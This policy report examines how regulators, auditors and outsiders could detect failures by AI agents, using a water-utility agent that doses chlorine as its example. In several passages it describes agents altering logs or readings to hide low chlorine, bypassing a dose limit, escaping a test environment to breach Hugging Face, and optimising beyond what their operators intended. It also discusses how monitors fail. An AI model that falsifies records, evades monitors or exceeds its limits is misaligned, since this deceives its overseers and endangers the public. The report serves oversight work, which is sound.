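None of these rules requires anyone to collect outcome data from outside the developer or operator. The EU AI Act comes closest. It lists AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk, and an agent that sets the chlorine dose probably counts, because its failure could endanger people's health. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The Act allows this data to come from deployers, such as the utility, or from other sources, but doesn't require any particular source. A provider might therefore comply using mostly records that its own agent helped to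 write.

The Act allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death, and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets similar deadlines for general-purpose models and suggests that developers look at outside sources such as news reports and incident databases. The European Commission can now fine the developers of these models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

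CIP-015-1 requires grid operators to monitor traffic inside the protected part of their networks. Older monitoring often covered only the boundary. Internal monitoring could reveal an agent contacting a device it has no reason to contact, but it would probably miss a harmful command sent by the usual route, since the traffic would look normal. The example utility should copy the standard's requirement to protect monitoring data against unauthorised deletion or change.

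The state laws apply to the companies that develop the most powerful models, not to the utilities that use them. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would exclude a month of slightly low chlorine that made nobody ill. California does let members of the public report incidents to the state.

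Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law requires each developer to "annually retain a third party" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026), so the developer hires the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial. The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, and doesn't measure what happens to people who depend on the model.

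Reporting deadlines, such as a 72-hour rule, depend on the company being able to detect incidents, because the clock starts only when the company learns of an incident or has reason to believe that one has occurred. If the agent's log is wrong and nobody has another source of information, the clock never starts and the company breaks no deadline by failing to report.

The most useful reporting duty for the example utility comes from US drinking-water rules that don't mention AI. If the chlorine in water leaving a plant that treats river water falls below 0.2 mg/L, the utility must tell the state by the end of the next business day. The rule applies whatever the cause, so nobody has to prove that the agent was at fault. Its weakness is that the utility measures the chlorine itself, and inspectors may rely on stored readings that the agent can change.

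It is also unclear who should do what when several companies share responsibility for an agent. A low chlorine dose might be caused by the model, the supplier that adapted it to the plant, or the engineer who entered the target. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a May 2026 meeting, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. Until those are settled, the utility's contract should name the person at each company who must receive an alarm and state how quickly they must receive it.

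### The October 2026 US practices

US agencies have started to recommend some of what the laws leave out. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which the government now calls super intelligence (SI) agents. The practices may also apply to organisations that deploy SI agents, and NSA (2026) strongly encourages everyone who uses these agents to adopt the guidance.

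The third practice is to watch for unexpected activity, and the fourth is to validate and secure the monitors. The utility could validate its channels by planting faults and secure them by removing the agent's account on the historian.

Another recommendation is to set up inbound channels through which affected third parties can report incidents. For the utility, this could be as simple as a phone number that the laboratory, the local hospital and customers can call. A person should answer it, because if the agent sorted the messages, the utility would be relying on the agent to report on itself.

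NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Their examples include unauthorised manipulation of physical equipment. This definition clearly covers an agent that bypasses the controller's dose limit, but not one that merely misjudges the effect of heavy rain, even if the misjudgement does more harm. The utility therefore needs its own reporting rule based on chlorine levels as well as one based on the agent's conduct.

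The guidance also recommends working with independent outside auditors. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as a warning against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The passage quoted there is narrower and calls for organisations to have both humans and AI systems test their controls before use. The concern is still real. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because of the amount of data involved.

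In the best-documented 2026 incident of agents leaving a test environment, Hugging Face, whose systems they entered, noticed before the developer, OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its monitoring caught the July intrusion before the company knew where the agents came from. OpenAI (2026) says that its security team also found the anomalous activity, but that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it by the time the two companies made contact. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, and Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed only after the threat was contained. In a separate incident a few days earlier, OpenAI noticed first because the agents caused an outage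 on its own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

### Embedded assessors

Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get much the same access to an AI company's internal systems, staff and documents as an employee, usually on site. Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely, which reveals little about how a company monitors the agents it uses itself. Nuclear power, banking and meat production already have on-site inspections.

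In March 2026, one employee of the research organisation METR spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, also a research organisation, investigated agent behaviour at OpenAI and spent six days on site. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

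Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A company could remove sensitive details from a report but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. Serious unsolved problems would go to the company's board and, if that failed, to the government.

Companies reasonably object that on-site evaluators may see trade secrets unrelated to their work, that the findings could create legal trouble, and that the work takes up staff time. The proposal deals with these problems through supervision, limits on what evaluators can take away, waiting periods before they can work for a competitor, and standard contracts. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators.

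The Gujarat trial suggests that it matters who selects and pays these evaluators. Charnock and colleagues include independence among the terms to agree in advance, but an evaluator that needs a company to invite it back has some of the same incentives as an auditor hired by the factory it audits. Paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them at random would be harder here, because few organisations can do the work. CyberScoop reports that critics already think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a small group of nonprofits and research organisations.

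If an embedded evaluator found that a model often hides low readings, the supplier could warn its customers, including the utility. But no one at the developer's office would see that a particular town's chlorine was low, so the utility would still need its tap samples.

### Looking for evidence in public

Outsiders can also monitor AI agents without being given access to them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether open-source intelligence, meaning investigation using publicly available information, could detect AI systems operating outside human control. It identifies 12 kinds of observable trace, based on a literature review and interviews with 14 experts. Its three priorities are conversations users have published, unexpected network connections, and differences between what an AI system tells its operators and what it does.

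One of the two scenarios Bollinger and colleagues describe fits the water utility well. An organisation deploys an agent for a legitimate purpose, and the agent optimises beyond what the organisation intended. They consider this the nearer-term risk because it requires no new AI capabilities. They also point out that operators tend to review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, so a monitor should track the operators as well as the agent. The utility could do this cheaply by counting how many of the agent's fault marks an operator checked each month.

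Bollinger and colleagues are somewhat optimistic in claiming that outsiders could use existing methods for all three priorities without help from AI companies. In their own table, they rate the feasibility of detecting unexpected connections as low unless a regulator provides access. They acknowledge that many of the most revealing records are private, that agents running on local computers leave fewer public traces, and that open-source methods cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They also have not validated the methods against real incidents.

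Their most important recommendation is steady funding from outside the AI industry for independent monitors. This follows the same logic as the central fund for auditors in Gujarat.

Residents could also monitor their own water. If a university gave chlorine test kits to 50 households across the town and each tested its water once a week, the university would collect about 2,600 readings a year without asking the utility for permission. Some volunteers would misread the colour chart or test water that had stood in the pipes overnight, so the utility should not shut down its agent over one bad result. Low readings from a dozen households in the same week would justify sending the technician.
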